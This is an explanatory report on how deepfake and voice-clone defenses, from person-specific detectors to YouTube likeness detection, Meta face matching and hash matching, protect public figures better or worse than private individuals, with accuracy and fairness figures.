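# Who AI impersonation defenses protect, from celebrities to private individuals

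## What each kind of protection needs from the person it protects

A deepfake is an image, video or recording made or altered with AI so that it appears to show a real person. A voice clone is synthetic speech that imitates a particular person's voice. Making a convincing deepfake used to take technical skill, but now a few typed instructions are often enough. In a poll accompanying *Deepfake Defences* (2024), a discussion paper from the UK communications regulator Ofcom, 43% of people aged 16 and over and half of children aged 8 to 15 believed they had come across a deepfake in the previous six months.

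Impersonation defenses are technical, platform or legal measures that companies, legislators and public agencies have introduced to prevent, detect or remove AI-made media copying a real person. Some work for anyone, but others work only for people who have supplied footage of themselves or proved who they are.

In May 2025, the actress Jamie Lee Curtis was trying to get an advertisement removed from Meta's platforms. Someone had changed her words in a real television interview so that she seemed to endorse a product. By her own account, she went through "every proper channel" and heard nothing. She then wrote a public post to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder, and the advertisement was gone two hours later, as Morris (2025) reported in *Jamie Lee Curtis publicly shamed Mark Zuckerberg to remove a deepfaked ad*.

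The second person has not been publicly named. In September 2025 an Instagram user posted an eight-second video of a woman adjusting a tight dress, with her underwear visible in a few frames. A friend reported it and then appealed, but nobody at Meta reviewed the report or the appeal. The woman could not easily report it herself because she had already closed her account. The friend turned to the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, and explained that the video was an AI-made impersonation. Meta's specialists then reviewed the video and left it up for adults because the woman had not reported it herself, so they had no indication that she was "a real person". The Board overruled them in its decision *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video*. The Board calls such material non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), meaning nude or sexual images of a person, real or AI-made,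 shared without that person's consent.

The third person is an illustrative example, not a documented individual. A grandparent answers the phone and hears the cloned voice of a grandchild, perhaps a teenager, who needs bail money at once and begs for secrecy. The teenager may never learn of the call. The US Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, warned families about such calls in November 2026. According to CyberSec24's *FTC Warns Families About Grandkid Emergency Scams* (2026), the callers pick up family details from social media and ask for money by wire transfer, cryptocurrency, payment app or gift card.

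### When a defense acts, and for whom

A defense can block generation, as when an AI generator refuses a request for a nude picture of a named person, detect a copy once it exists, remove the copy from wherever people see it, or warn the person it is meant to deceive. Ofcom divides defenses slightly differently, into prevention, embedding, detection and enforcement. Embedding means attaching a watermark, label or record of origin to synthetic media when a tool makes them, which later helps with both detection and warning. Ofcom's scheme addresses developers and online services, and has no separate category for protecting the person being deceived, such as a grandparent who gets a phone call in a cloned voice. A platform has no post to label or take down in that case. Unless the maker of the voice tool blocked the clone or something on the line detects it, the only protection left is the grandparent's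 own suspicion.

The call also involves two people whom discussions of deepfakes tend to conflate: the person copied and the person deceived. They are often strangers. *Ioan Gruffudd Says 'Explicit and Disturbing' AI Scam Convinced Fan* (Patton, 2026) describes how the actor warned his fans about a scammer using his likeness after one of them came to believe she was having an affair with him. The two can also be relatives, as in *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026), where the scammers copied the daughter's voice to target her mother.

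Sexual deepfakes can harm someone without deceiving anyone. Ofcom notes that a fake video of a female political candidate can damage her reputation and well-being even when viewers know it is fake. An "AI-generated" label can therefore help a person who is about to send money, but it does very little for the woman on Instagram. The Oversight Board rejected labeling as a remedy in her case because the harm comes from people sharing and watching the video, whatever they believe about it.

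A defense may take its information from one person and protect another. When Meta checks a suspicious advertisement against an actor's face, much of the benefit goes to viewers who would otherwise have lost money. Other defenses require no face scan or passport from anyone. These include the family safe word recommended in Arshad's article and the advice in a Federal Trade Commission (2023) leaflet for families, which is to stop, look up the relative's number yourself, and call another family member to check the story. Anyone can follow such advice, though it depends on a frightened person remembering it.

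### Three things to compare a suspect file with

Automated detection always involves a comparison, and what the system compares with largely settles what it has to ask of the person copied.

Some defenses look for traces of AI generation and need nothing from the person copied. A reference-free detector searches a file for the marks that AI tools leave behind, while other systems read a watermark or record of origin that the generator attached on purpose. *Identity-Driven DeepFake Detection* (2020) pointed out that detection accuracy falls significantly when the marks are unfamiliar or too faint to find. People with bad intentions can also strip out watermarks. Even a better detector would show only that AI made the file, not whether the person in it exists or agreed to it. Meta relied on this distinction in *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video* (2026), its reply to the Board, when it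 declined to treat AI generation as a sign of missing consent, reasoning that some people willingly share such images of themselves.

A second kind of system compares the file with a template, a stored numerical description of a person's face or voice. Building a template takes reference media, which are genuine photos, video or audio of the person. Registering someone for this purpose is called enrollment, and it usually requires proof of identity and a face or voice sample. YouTube's likeness detection searches new uploads for an enrolled person's face and shows that person the matches. A match means only that the face seems to be there, and YouTube warns that the results may include real footage. A person-of-interest detector also compares faces or voices, but it starts from a video that supposedly shows a given person and measures how closely it resembles genuine videos of that person.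 *MOTIF* (2026), a recent detector of this type, flags the video as fake if the similarity score falls below a threshold.

Protections differ widely in how much reference media they need. YouTube asks for a brief selfie video and adds images from the person's own uploads. *Audio-Visual Person-of-Interest DeepFake Detection* (2022) reports that person-specific detectors often needed several hours of footage. *CUPID* (2026) still describes the approach as exploiting the large stock of interviews, speeches and public appearances available for the person it protects, which most people don't have.

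The remaining option is hash matching, which finds copies of an image already known to be harmful by comparing short digital fingerprints computed from the files, so a platform need not store the image itself. StopNCII does this for adults, and the Take It Down service, run by the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, does it for images of minors. The service is separate from the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a 2025 US law that makes it a crime to publish non-consensual intimate images, including deepfakes, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them after a notice. Ofcom now recommends hash matching to platforms, as Biometric Update reported in *UK regulator backs automated systems to detect explicit deepfakes*.

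Fingerprinting an image works as well for a private individual as for a celebrity, and it doesn't require the name of the person pictured. The fingerprint can also be computed before anyone posts the file, which matters in sextortion, where someone threatens to share sexual images of a person, real or fake, to get money, more images or compliance. But somebody must have the file to compute its fingerprint, and a newly generated fake of the same person will not match the old one.

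### What a defense may demand

To use YouTube's likeness detection, a person must be over 18, own or manage a channel, and submit a government-issued ID and a selfie video. Verification can take five days. The tool then scans only new uploads, and only for faces, though voice detection is planned.

These requirements guard against real risks. YouTube says its identity check is meant to prevent fraudulent and abusive enrollment. Without it, a stalker could enroll a woman's face and receive a list of the new videos she appears in. Meta doesn't rely on reports from friends because it cannot verify at scale that a friend is authorized to act, and false claims could take down pictures that consenting adults chose to share. But these safeguards are hardest on people who can offer the least proof, such as the woman in the Instagram case, who had no account.

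| Demand | Where it arises | Who may be unable to meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Reference media | Person-of-interest detectors (up to hours of footage); YouTube likeness detection (a selfie video) | People with little genuine footage, for the detectors |
| Identity documents | YouTube likeness detection | People without an ID, or unwilling to hand it over |
| An account | YouTube likeness detection; in practice, reporting to Meta | People who left the platform or never joined |
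| Minimum age | YouTube likeness detection (over 18) | Minors |
| Knowledge that the fake exists | Reports to platforms; notices under the TAKE IT DOWN Act | People copied in calls, private messages or closed groups |
| A copy of the fake | Hash matching | People threatened with an image they have never received |
| Proof of non-consent | Meta's rule on NCII | People who cannot report in person |
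| Money | Private takedown firms | Most people |
| A contact at the platform | Escalation when ordinary reports fail | People without an audience or an intermediary |

As an example of the row on money, the actor Keanu Reeves pays a Seattle company, Loti AI, thousands of dollars a month to find and remove fake accounts in his name, and the company sent nearly 40,000 takedown requests for him in a year, according to Malay Mail (2025). As proof of non-consent, Meta accepts a report from the person depicted, a vengeful caption or comment, or confirmation from an independent source such as the police, the press or an organization that represents victims. The Oversight Board concluded that for people who are not public figures, only their own report works.

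The table leaves out one condition, being a public figure, because people can't simply choose to meet it. Meta's face matching against scam advertisements covers public figures, and Meta decides whom to approach. The system compares faces in a suspect advertisement with the public figure's own Facebook and Instagram profile pictures. By September 2025 it covered nearly 500,000 people, according to Meta's *Testing New Ways to Combat Scams and Help Restore Access* (2024), which the company has kept updating. In this report, a public figure is someone whom a platform or a law treats as widely known, and everyone else is a private individual. The definition varies from rule to rule, so a local politician or a teacher with a popular video channel could be classed as either.

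### Does protection follow the verified media footprint?

A person's verified media footprint is the public media known to be genuine and tied to that person's confirmed identity. The claim to test is that defenses work better for people with a larger footprint. A fair amount of evidence already supports it. Person-of-interest detectors rely on public footage, and Meta matches the faces of half a million public figures, while the woman on Instagram had no such protection. The Oversight Board considers that public figures have more meaningful ways to report abuse than other people do.

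However, the footprint has two parts, footage and confirmed identity, and a person can have one without the other. YouTube first offered likeness detection to creators in its Partner Program, and its *Expanding likeness detection to civic leaders and journalists* records the addition of a pilot group of officials, political candidates and journalists. Those groups fit the claim, but TechRadar has since reported that YouTube is opening the tool to all channel owners over 18. An adult with a channel, an ID and a phone can now make the necessary reference media in a minute, without any existing public footage. Hash matching needs neither footage nor confirmed identity. The absence of face matching for private individuals is also partly a choice, since the Oversight Board considered an opt-in version for everyone and rejected it, citing privacy, surveillance, bias and the harm facial recognition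 has done to marginalized groups.

Fame protects people in a different way from verified footage. Few people have more genuine footage attached to a confirmed name than Curtis, and Meta had been testing its face matching since October 2024, yet the fake advertisement ran and the ordinary channels didn't help her. Her audience did, and someone else could upload hours of verified video without having an audience to turn to.

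Fame also has disadvantages that the claim leaves out. It gives impersonators public footage to work from, such as the real interview used to make the advertisement with Curtis, and they do not need much. Meta's *AI-Generated Video of Female Campaigner* (2026) concerns a volunteer for a women's health campaign whose interview with a news outlet was turned into a video in which she appears to claim an official health post and give advice she never gave. Scammers constantly impersonate Reeves even though he is not on social media.

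Some legal protections are narrower for public figures, because people need to be able to criticize and mock them. Platforms may weigh this too, and YouTube can refuse a removal request if the content is parody or satire. Even people with very large verified media footprints have sought more legal protection. *Judi Dench and Cate Blanchett among actors urging UK government* (Euronews, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Judi Dench, Cate Blanchett, Kate Winslet and Ian McKellen signed an open letter from the actors' union Equity asking the UK government for "personality rights" against unauthorized deepfakes.

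## Deepfake detectors with and without real footage of the person

The first detectors tailored to a single person were built for heads of state and candidates for high office. In *Protecting World Leaders Against Deep Fakes*, Agarwal, Farid and colleagues (2019) built theirs on the idea that people move their faces and heads in fairly distinctive ways when they speak. A deepfake tends to disrupt these patterns, either because someone else's performance drives the expressions or because the software changes only the mouth.

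The researchers built models of five American politicians from YouTube videos. They kept only passages in which the politician talked for at least ten seconds without a break, alone in the picture, in front of a nearly still camera. This excluded about half of the footage.

| Politician | Hours downloaded | Hours used |
|---|---|---|
| Barack Obama | 18.9 | 12.5 |
| Donald Trump | 11.2 | 6.1 |
| Bernie Sanders | 8.2 | 4.1 |
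| Hillary Clinton | 5.6 | 2.4 |
| Elizabeth Warren | 4.4 | 2.2 |

Software measured 20 features in each frame, such as the lift of the upper lip and the tilt of the head, and calculated how closely each pair of features moved together over ten seconds. Each clip became a list of 190 numbers, one for each pair. A classifier learned which lists were normal for that politician and treated anything else as suspect. Training it required genuine footage of the politician but no deepfakes.

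A common measure of accuracy is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a detector ranks a random genuine video as more genuine than a random fake. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. In the anonymous review draft of *Protecting World Leaders Against Deep Fakes* (2019), the AUC for ten-second clips with swapped faces was 98% for Warren, 96% for Sanders, 95% for Clinton and Obama, and 90% for Trump. Warren's model used the least footage and Trump's used nearly three times as much, so more footage did not clearly improve accuracy beyond a couple of hours. Fakes that changed only the mouth were harder to detect. At a threshold that accepted only 1% of such fakes of Obama, the model also rejected 70% of his genuine ten-second clips, although a version with fewer features did better.

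Other researchers kept training a separate model for each person. Rahman, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Individualized Deepfake Detection Exploiting Traces Due to Double Neural-Network Operations*, designed a detector for journalists that covers 45 public figures, and trained one of its components separately for each of them. Libourel and Dugelay, in *You're not acting like yourself*, gathered 4 hours 43 minutes of footage of the former French minister Najat Vallaud-Belkacem, just under three hours of Obama and an hour and a half of Trump, and reached AUCs of 91% to 94% on deepfakes of them. They concede that their method is hard to extend to everyone. Few private individuals have an hour and a half of footage of themselves talking to a camera, or know someone who would train a neural network on it.

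### One model for people it has never seen

POI-Forensics, the detector described in *Audio-Visual Person-of-Interest DeepFake Detection*, doesn't need a separate model for each person. Its developers trained it once, on genuine videos of several thousand people talking, and it can check people who were not among them.

Training starts by cutting the videos into three-second segments. One neural network turns the face in each segment into 256 numbers, and another does the same for the sound. Each list of numbers, called an embedding, works like a position on a map. In each round, the system takes eight segments from each of eight people and adjusts both networks so that segments of the same person move closer together and segments of different people move apart, a method called contrastive learning. After many rounds, the networks have learned what distinguishes people in general, so they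 can also place people who weren't in the training videos on the map.

To protect someone, the system needs at least ten genuine videos of about 30 seconds each, which yield 100 reference segments. It compares a suspect segment *c* with every reference segment *i* and keeps the best match:

S(c, i) = −(distance between the embeddings of c and i)² / 0.01

s(c) = the largest S(c, i) over all reference segments i

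Identical embeddings would score zero, and the score becomes more negative as they move apart. Some people look and sound much the same in every video and others vary a lot, so a fixed cut-off would be unfair to the variable ones. The system therefore also compares the person's genuine videos with one another, finds the mean μ and standard deviation σ of those best matches, and rescales:

z(c) = (s(c) − μ) / σ

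The detector flags the segment as fake if z(c) is below a threshold *t*. The developers assume that the scores of genuine segments follow a standard normal distribution. Under that assumption, t = −1.28 wrongly flags 10% of genuine segments, the false alarm rate they chose for their tests.

In a made-up case with three reference segments, the squared distances from the suspect segment are 0.62, 0.50 and 0.71. The similarities are −62, −50 and −71, so the best match is −50. If the person's genuine segments average −30 with a standard deviation of 8, then z = (−50 + 30) / 8 = −2.5. This is well below −1.28, so the system flags the segment. A segment whose best match was −36 would get z = −0.75 and pass. The full system calculates z for the face, the voice and the two together, takes the lowest of the three, and averages it over the whole video.

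Across four test collections, the developers report an average AUC of 94.6% for good-quality videos and 93.9% for heavily compressed ones. Much of this accuracy comes from the voice. In a test on more than 140 people, comparing only the voice gave an average AUC of 85%, while comparing only the face gave 68%. When the forger changed the picture but kept the person's real voice, the full system caught only 37% of the fakes at the 10% false alarm rate, compared with 96% when both picture and voice were fake. This is a serious weakness for people like the woman in the Instagram case, who was harmed by what the video showed.

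Other groups have since measured lower figures for the same detector. *CUPID* reported an average AUC of 81% and *MOTIF* 76%, both with the sound switched off. In *Referee*, Boo, Lee and Lee (2025) kept the sound and got 70.5% on a sample of Korean deepfakes, while the detector's developers had reported 89.9% on videos from the same collection. Accuracy depends heavily on which fakes the testers pick, so a lead of two or three points in a paper's own tests is little evidence that one detector is better than another.

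### From ten videos to one photo

Five minutes of video is far less than Obama's twelve and a half hours, and the number of different recordings matters more than their total length. The AUC of POI-Forensics never rose above 84% with a single reference video, however long, but reached 92% with 40 or more segments from several videos. *CUPID*, published in June 2026, reports the same pattern. This detector flattens each face onto a standard map, so that features such as the nose always sit in the same place, and compares ten frames from each of ten genuine videos with the suspect one. Going from one reference video to ten raised the AUC by 11 points on deepfakes of celebrities, while taking more frames from the same video barely helped. Ten short clips recorded on different days would therefore probably work better than an hour-long lecture, and many people with a phone have that many clips.

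Referee, a detector by Boo and colleagues, uses only one three-second reference clip, and cutting the clip to one second left the AUC unchanged at 99.7%. But the reference may contribute very little in that test, since removing the part of the system that brings in the reference person's identity lowered the AUC only to 99.3%. Unlike POI-Forensics, Referee also learns from fakes, and the training and test videos came from the same collection, so it could do well by recognizing familiar kinds of forgery. On a different collection, FaceForensics++, its AUC was 80%.

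FACTOR has a better claim to need almost no reference material. Reiss, Cavia and Hoshen (2025), in *Enabling Users to Falsify Deepfake Attacks*, designed it for the person under attack, who supplies one or more photos of their own face. An ordinary face recognition model, used without retraining, converts the photos and the suspect face into lists of numbers. FACTOR's "truth score" is the cosine similarity between the suspect face and the nearest reference photo, which measures how closely their two lists point in the same direction. A low score means the suspect face does not closely match the person it supposedly shows. This works because face-swapping tools tend to produce a face that convinces viewers but differs measurably from the real one.

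On three collections of face swaps, FACTOR's AUC was between 96% and 99.7%. Eight detectors that use no reference images, all trained on a different collection, scored between 61% and 82%. Using one reference image instead of many made FACTOR only slightly less accurate, and the choice of image hardly mattered.

| Detector | Source | Genuine media of the person | Effect of having less |
|---|---|---|---|
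| Models of five politicians | Agarwal and colleagues | 2.2 to 12.5 hours of usable video | Warren's model had the least footage and did as well as the others |
| Models of three politicians | Libourel and Dugelay | 1.5 to 4.7 hours of video | Similar accuracy for all three |
| POI-Forensics | *Audio-Visual Person-of-Interest DeepFake Detection* | Ten videos of about 30 seconds | AUC of 84% or less with one video |
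| CUPID | *CUPID* | Ten videos, ten frames from each | Up to 11 points lower with one video of good quality |
| Referee | Boo and colleagues | One clip of 3 seconds | No change in AUC with 1 second |
| FACTOR | Reiss and colleagues | A few photos | Slightly lower with one photo |

FACTOR's photo comparison catches only a face that is not really the person's. Reiss and colleagues state that it does not deal with media in which the identity is right and something else has changed. The advertisement that misused Jamie Lee Curtis started from a real interview, so her face would presumably have matched. A tool that removes the clothes from a real photo also leaves the face unchanged. For altered speech, the researchers offer an extension that checks whether the lips match the sound. It needs no photo of anyone, so it would also work for somebody who cannot supply one. The photo comparison depends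 on generators failing to copy a face exactly. Two of the three face-swap collections date from 2019 and 2020, and newer generators may come closer.

### What a private individual would still lack

Much of this research assumes a famous victim. *Protecting Celebrities from DeepFake with Identity Consistency Transformer* (2022) describes one detector, and Rahman and colleagues write that victims are most often public figures. *MOTIF*, from October 2026, defines the person of interest as a public figure and concludes that genuine recordings must be abundant. This might suggest that private individuals cannot have this kind of protection.

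Neither the amount of footage nor the range of people in the tests suggests that a person has to be famous for these detectors to work. Some collections consist of celebrities, including the 500 in FakeAVCeleb. But the 43 people in DF-TIMIT sat for recordings in a controlled setting, DeepSpeak contains 500 participants, and *AI-Face* (Lin, Santosh and colleagues, 2024) lists the DFDC and DFD collections as self-recorded. In CUPID's tests, the AUC was 90% for the celebrities, 88% for the DeepSpeak participants and 100% for DF-TIMIT, whose older fakes are easy to catch.

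Private individuals face a different obstacle because a person-of-interest detector has to know whom a video supposedly shows. Everybody recognizes a president, but a fake of a student may circulate without a name, among people who recognize her and have no reason to report it. The 2022 celebrity detector gets around this problem by searching all its genuine photos for the nearest face, but that helps only people whose photos are in the collection. The search also gets harder as the collection grows. When POI-Forensics embeddings were used to identify who was speaking, accuracy was 91% with 10 candidates and 73% with 200. Dedicated face recognition is better suited to searching, and platforms use it for enrolled people, though it produces some false matches.

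A person who knows about the fake doesn't face this obstacle, because she can identify herself as the one being impersonated. FACTOR relies on this. An earlier version, *Detecting Deepfakes Without Seeing Any* (2023), proposed taking the reference photos from the web or from the person "looking to clear their name". She still needs a copy of the fake, so this doesn't work for a cloned voice on a phone call that nobody recorded.

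Someone also has to run the check. The code for FACTOR and POI-Forensics is public, and computing power is hardly a barrier, since CUPID needs about 0.16 seconds per video. But a teenager or a pensioner is unlikely to install research software, and a school or platform has little reason to accept a score that the complainant produced at home. A trusted organization could run the check for them, but it would have to confirm that the reference photos show the person complaining, because photos of someone else would make a genuine video look fake. This again requires an identity check, although a caseworker who meets the person could do it without a passport scan or an account.

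The organization would also have to choose a threshold. In the CUPID and MOTIF tests, researchers used the best threshold for each person, which they could find only because they already knew which videos were fake. Someone new to the system would have no such labeled videos. When everyone in a collection shared one threshold, CUPID's accuracy fell from 88% to 83%. That loss is tolerable if the tool advises a human reviewer, but 83% accuracy is a poor basis for removing videos automatically.

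One photo or ten clips can be enough to detect some kinds of fake, and most adults could supply them. I think private individuals are still at a disadvantage mainly because they have no one whose job it is to take the photo, run the software and act on the result.

### Detectors that need nothing from the person

Reference-free detectors don't need real footage of the person, so in principle they protect private individuals as well as they protect public figures. However, they are less accurate in the conditions that matter most.

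The 2022 celebrity detector works with or without reference photos of the person, so its results show how much the photos help. Without them, it checks whether the inner and outer parts of the face seem to belong to the same person, since a face swap usually replaces only the inner part. With them, it also compares both parts with the genuine photos. In tests reported in *Audio-Visual Person-of-Interest DeepFake Detection*, adding the photos raised the detector's average AUC from 74% to 85% on good-quality videos and from 71% to 83% on compressed ones.

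Detectors can become much less accurate on fakes made with an unfamiliar tool, and victims cannot choose which tool a forger uses. Reiss and colleagues measured this drop using two face-swapping methods from the same collection. Xception, a widely used detector, was trained on fakes made with the first method and had an AUC of 96% on that method but 74% on the second. Another detector, F3Net, fell from 97% to 80%.

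Compression does even more damage. Video platforms shrink files when people upload them, which destroys many of the faint traces that reference-free detectors depend on. *MOTIF* tests this directly by recompressing every video to imitate such a platform. LipForensics, a reference-free detector that analyzes mouth movements, was the most accurate of the seven detectors on the original files, with an average AUC of 95%, but fell to 70% on the compressed files. The four reference-free detectors lost about 25 points on average. MOTIF, which compares the shape and movement of the face with genuine videos, lost less than 5 and ended up at 86%, making it more accurate than LipForensics on the kind of file that people actually receive. This is the strongest technical evidence for the claim that a verified media footprint brings better protection, though the footprint can be small and private.

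Reference media do not make detection reliable in every case. On one set of lip-sync fakes, MOTIF, which uses real footage of the person, had an AUC of only 64% even before compression, against 96% for LipForensics, which does not. When the face is genuine and only the mouth has changed, comparing the face with real footage provides little evidence of a fake. A service for victims would benefit from running both kinds of detector.

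Detector performance also varies widely between individuals, which averages can hide. Libourel and Dugelay tested two reference-free detectors on their three politicians. One had an AUC of 82% for Obama and 67% for Vallaud-Belkacem, and the other had 96% for Obama and 79% for Trump. They suggest that Obama's results were better because the videos driving the fakes mostly showed white actors, which made the manipulation more noticeable on him. Three people are too few to establish that explanation, but the results do show that a detector's average performance may not reflect how well it protects a particular person.

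### Error gaps between groups

Trinh and Liu examined three popular detectors in 2021 and found sizable gaps in error rates between racial groups, according to the review of earlier work in *Toward Calibrated, Fair, and accurate Deepfake Detection* (2026). Another analysis from that year found that leading detectors performed worse on people with darker skin. Unbalanced training data are one likely cause. *Age-Diverse Deepfake Dataset* (2025) describes how detectors trained on such data do worse on under-represented groups even when their overall accuracy is high.

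The largest test so far uses AI-Face, a dataset Lin and colleagues assembled from about 1.2 million AI-made face images, covering 37 generation methods, and 400,000 real ones. They estimated each person's skin tone from the skin color in the image, and used software to label gender and age where no record existed. In *Intersectional Invariant Learning for Fair Deepfake Detection*, Ezeakunne, Olabamipe and colleagues (2026) compare their new detector with ten existing ones on AI-Face.

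Their main measure compares groups on the share of fakes that the detector catches and the share of real images that it wrongly flags. It finds the gap between the best and worst groups on each share and reports the larger gap. For example, if a detector wrongly flagged 3% of real images of young adults and 23% of real images of children, the reported gap would be at least 20 percentage points.

| Groups compared by | Smallest gap among the ten detectors | Largest gap among the ten | New detector |
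|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 3.2 points | 6.3 points | 0.6 points |
| Skin tone | 6.5 points | 19.9 points | 0.7 points |
| Age | 6.8 points | 47.5 points | 1.1 points |
| Gender and skin tone together | 9.6 points | 21.4 points | 1.5 points |

All ten existing detectors had an overall AUC of about 98% or 99%, so a buyer who looked only at that figure would see almost no difference between them. Overall accuracy also hides the problem. It never differed by more than 4.4 points between skin tones, partly because this collection has three fakes for every real image, so mistakes about real images have little effect on the score. Those mistakes can matter a lot to the people concerned. If a woman submits a genuine video as evidence of harassment, the chance that a detector wrongly calls it fake may depend on her age or skin tone.

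The gaps show how much results differ between groups, but not which groups fare worse. The skin-tone row therefore doesn't show whether the detectors penalize dark skin, as the 2021 findings would suggest. The gap could instead reflect worse results on light skin, because the lightest tones make up under 1% of the images in AI-Face. In the training data, medium-skinned women outnumber light-skinned men, the smallest of the six groups by gender and skin tone, by more than a hundred to one. Age shows the widest gaps for nine of the ten detectors, which is worrying because schools and parents might use these tools.

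Ezeakunne and colleagues trace part of the problem to how detectors respond to skin. Maps of the image areas that influenced two detectors showed broad activity across the skin, whose texture varies with age and between people. Their training method alternates between two steps. It sorts the groups so that the detector's errors differ as much as possible between them, then pushes the detector toward features that work equally well in all of them. This discourages the detector from relying on skin texture that reveals fakes in one group but misleads in another. The training also draws evenly from the groups and penalizes differences in false alarms. That penalty is risky by itself because a detector can satisfy it by calling every image fake, as happened in a smaller trial without the step that seeks shared features.

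The new detector also had the highest AUC of the eleven, so fairness did not reduce accuracy here. However, its training and test images come from the same collection, and gaps of about one point may not hold for images that come from an unfamiliar generator or were compressed on upload. The share of images it flagged as fake still varied by 14 points between age groups, more than for eight of the ten older detectors, though some of that variation may reflect how many fakes each age group contains.

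Detectors that use reference media can have gaps too, since they are also trained on a particular set of people. *CUPID* reached an AUC of only 79% on the Korean collection KoDF, and its developers suspect this is because Koreans are rare in their training videos. That can't be the whole explanation, because *MOTIF*, which comes from the same laboratory and was trained on videos from the same source, scored 95% on KoDF. MOTIF uses the shape and movement of the face, whereas CUPID uses the colors and texture of the skin, so what a detector measures may matter as much as whom it was trained on.

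AI-Face consists of still images without sound, so it cannot show whether detection is worse for some languages or accents, or whether detectors miss voice clones. The Korean videos provide limited evidence about language. Boo and colleagues compared detectors on 100 real and 100 fake clips. Referee and the best reference-free detector both had AUCs of about 99% without any training on Korean deepfakes, while two older detectors that use reference media had AUCs of 62% and 70%. A detector can therefore still work when the language changes. But this test was possible because Korean has a large deepfake collection, and speakers of a language without one have no comparable figure.

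*Toward Calibrated, Fair, and accurate Deepfake Detection* includes the option of giving each demographic group its own threshold, which is easier than retraining the detector. However, whoever runs the check must first assign the face to a group, so a detector that otherwise needs no information about the person would depend on someone's guess about their race, age or gender.

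## Face matching for enrolled people on YouTube and Meta

YouTube keeps enrolled people's reference media, compares it with new uploads and has reviewers who can take a video down. A private individual would struggle to arrange much of this alone. Meta does something similar for public figures whose faces appear in scam advertisements.

### From selfie to removal request

Suppose a chemistry teacher with a small YouTube channel worries that someone might make a fake video of her. In YouTube Studio, the dashboard for channel owners, she agrees to let YouTube search for her face with biometric technology. She then scans a QR code with her phone to submit her ID and a selfie video, according to Engadget's *YouTube's AI deepfake detection tool is now available to all creators*.

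Her template also draws on her own uploads, so having more of them could still improve the matching. A hundred recorded lessons show her from more angles and in more kinds of light than a selfie does. The advantage may be small, since the FACTOR detector lost little accuracy when it had only one photo.

The system searches each new video once. It locates every face, compares the faces with the templates of enrolled people and discards the data on faces that match nobody. It does not go back to older videos (Rijo, 2026, *Likeness detection*). If a pupil posts a fake of a teacher on Monday and the teacher finishes enrolling on Friday, the system will miss it. Enrollment therefore suits people who expect impersonation. Most private individuals have no reason to think about it until a fake has appeared, and by then they need the ordinary complaint form.

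When the system finds the teacher's face in a later upload, it adds the video to a review list, which she can filter by views or by the channel's subscriber count. She can ask YouTube to remove a video for violating her privacy, or archive it, which leaves it online. If a match is real footage, such as a clip of a lesson that another channel has reposted, YouTube won't remove it under its privacy rules, but she can make a copyright request if the recording is hers.

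A reviewer handling a privacy request may see a still from the teacher's selfie video, which helps identify her. Music Business Worldwide's *You can now make takedown requests for AI-generated YouTube videos* lists the factors that YouTube said in 2024 its reviewers consider. They include whether the video is synthetic and realistic, whether the uploader disclosed that AI made it, whether the person is uniquely identifiable, and whether the video has value as parody, satire or public interest. Reviewers also consider whether it shows a well-known person committing a crime, acting violently or endorsing a product or candidate. That factor wouldn't cover a fake of the teacher promoting a cryptocurrency, because she isn't well known, but the others could still justify removing it.

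### Claims that block a video

A privacy complaint can lead to a likeness claim, which can block the video for all viewers. On August 19, 2026, YouTube announced that it would list these claims next to copyright claims in YouTube Studio and give uploaders four grounds for disputing them. Rijo (2026) writes in *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos* that the claims were not new, because YouTube had already documented the rules behind them.

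An uploader can argue that the person gave explicit consent, that the video is parody, satire or in the public interest, that nobody altered it or made it with AI, or that the match is false and the person does not appear in it. The announcement included no timetable for deciding disputes and no commitment to human review of each one. A likeness claim carries no strike, the penalty YouTube uses against channels that break its rules, so claims alone do little to deter someone who keeps uploading fakes.

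In a smaller change that could matter a lot to the teacher, the page where the uploader manages the video will show who filed the claim and whose likeness the system detected. In May, PPC Land, the marketing news site that Rijo runs, reported that YouTube did not give the complainant's name to the uploader. A film star loses little when an uploader learns that her representatives complained, but a woman whose harasser posted the video may not want him to know that she has found it. If he knew her only from a photo, he could learn her name from the claim.

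Anyone with editing rights on a channel can also open the review list and see the matches. If several people have enrolled through the same channel, YouTube shows each person's full legal name beside the videos that contain their face. This is convenient for a celebrity's staff, but if the teacher enrolled through her school's channel, a colleague who edits the school's videos could see a sexual fake of her before she did.

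### Few requests, and an exception for parody

YouTube says that people who use the tool ask it to remove relatively few videos. Amjad Hanif, the company's vice president of creator products, described most matches as "fairly benign or additive to their overall business" in Axios' *YouTube expands deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists*, published when the pilot for those groups began. YouTube did not say how many matches or removal requests there were.

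Hanif's remark is about creators who already earned money from YouTube. They often benefit when a fan's edit or a joke spreads their name, and YouTube is considering letting them earn money from videos that use their faces. The teacher has no YouTube business that could benefit. Because the list also includes real footage, a low rate of removal requests is weak evidence of how many of the fakes did harm. Some cases in the same period were serious, such as the scam videos PPC Land documented in January 2026, which used a financial creator's likeness and stayed up while YouTube responded slowly.

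The parody exception probably weakens protection for politicians more than for anyone else. When YouTube invited them into the pilot, it said it would keep protecting parody and satire, even of world leaders. Even if detection works very well, a senator may therefore fail to get a mocking deepfake removed. A reviewer has less reason to find public interest in a fake of a chemistry teacher, though a pupil could still defend it as a joke.

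### Who got access, and when

YouTube started with celebrities and reached ordinary adults about 17 months later.

| Date | Who | Access |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Actors and athletes, through Creative Artists Agency | Partnership announced, with tests to follow in early 2025 |
| April 2025 | Selected creators, including MrBeast and Marques Brownlee | Pilot |
| October 21, 2025 | Creators in the Partner Program | First wave, with the rest due by January 2026 |
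| March 10, 2026 | Selected officials, candidates and journalists | Pilot |
| April 21, 2026 | Entertainers, talent agencies and management companies | General access for this group |
| May 16, 2026 | All adult creators | Gradual rollout over the following weeks |
| September 2026 | Creators using likeness detection | Speaking-voice matching announced for later in the year |
| December 4, 2026 | Participating music artists and their representatives | Start of singing-voice detection |

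In its announcement *The next 20*, YouTube promised likeness detection only to members of its Partner Program, although Axios' September headline was *YouTube expands likeness detection to all creators* (2025). At that time, members needed at least 1,000 subscribers and a minimum amount of viewing. YouTube gave earlier access to members who "may have the most immediate use for the tool" (MacRumors, 2025). It would not tell Axios who was in the political pilot, even when asked about President Trump.

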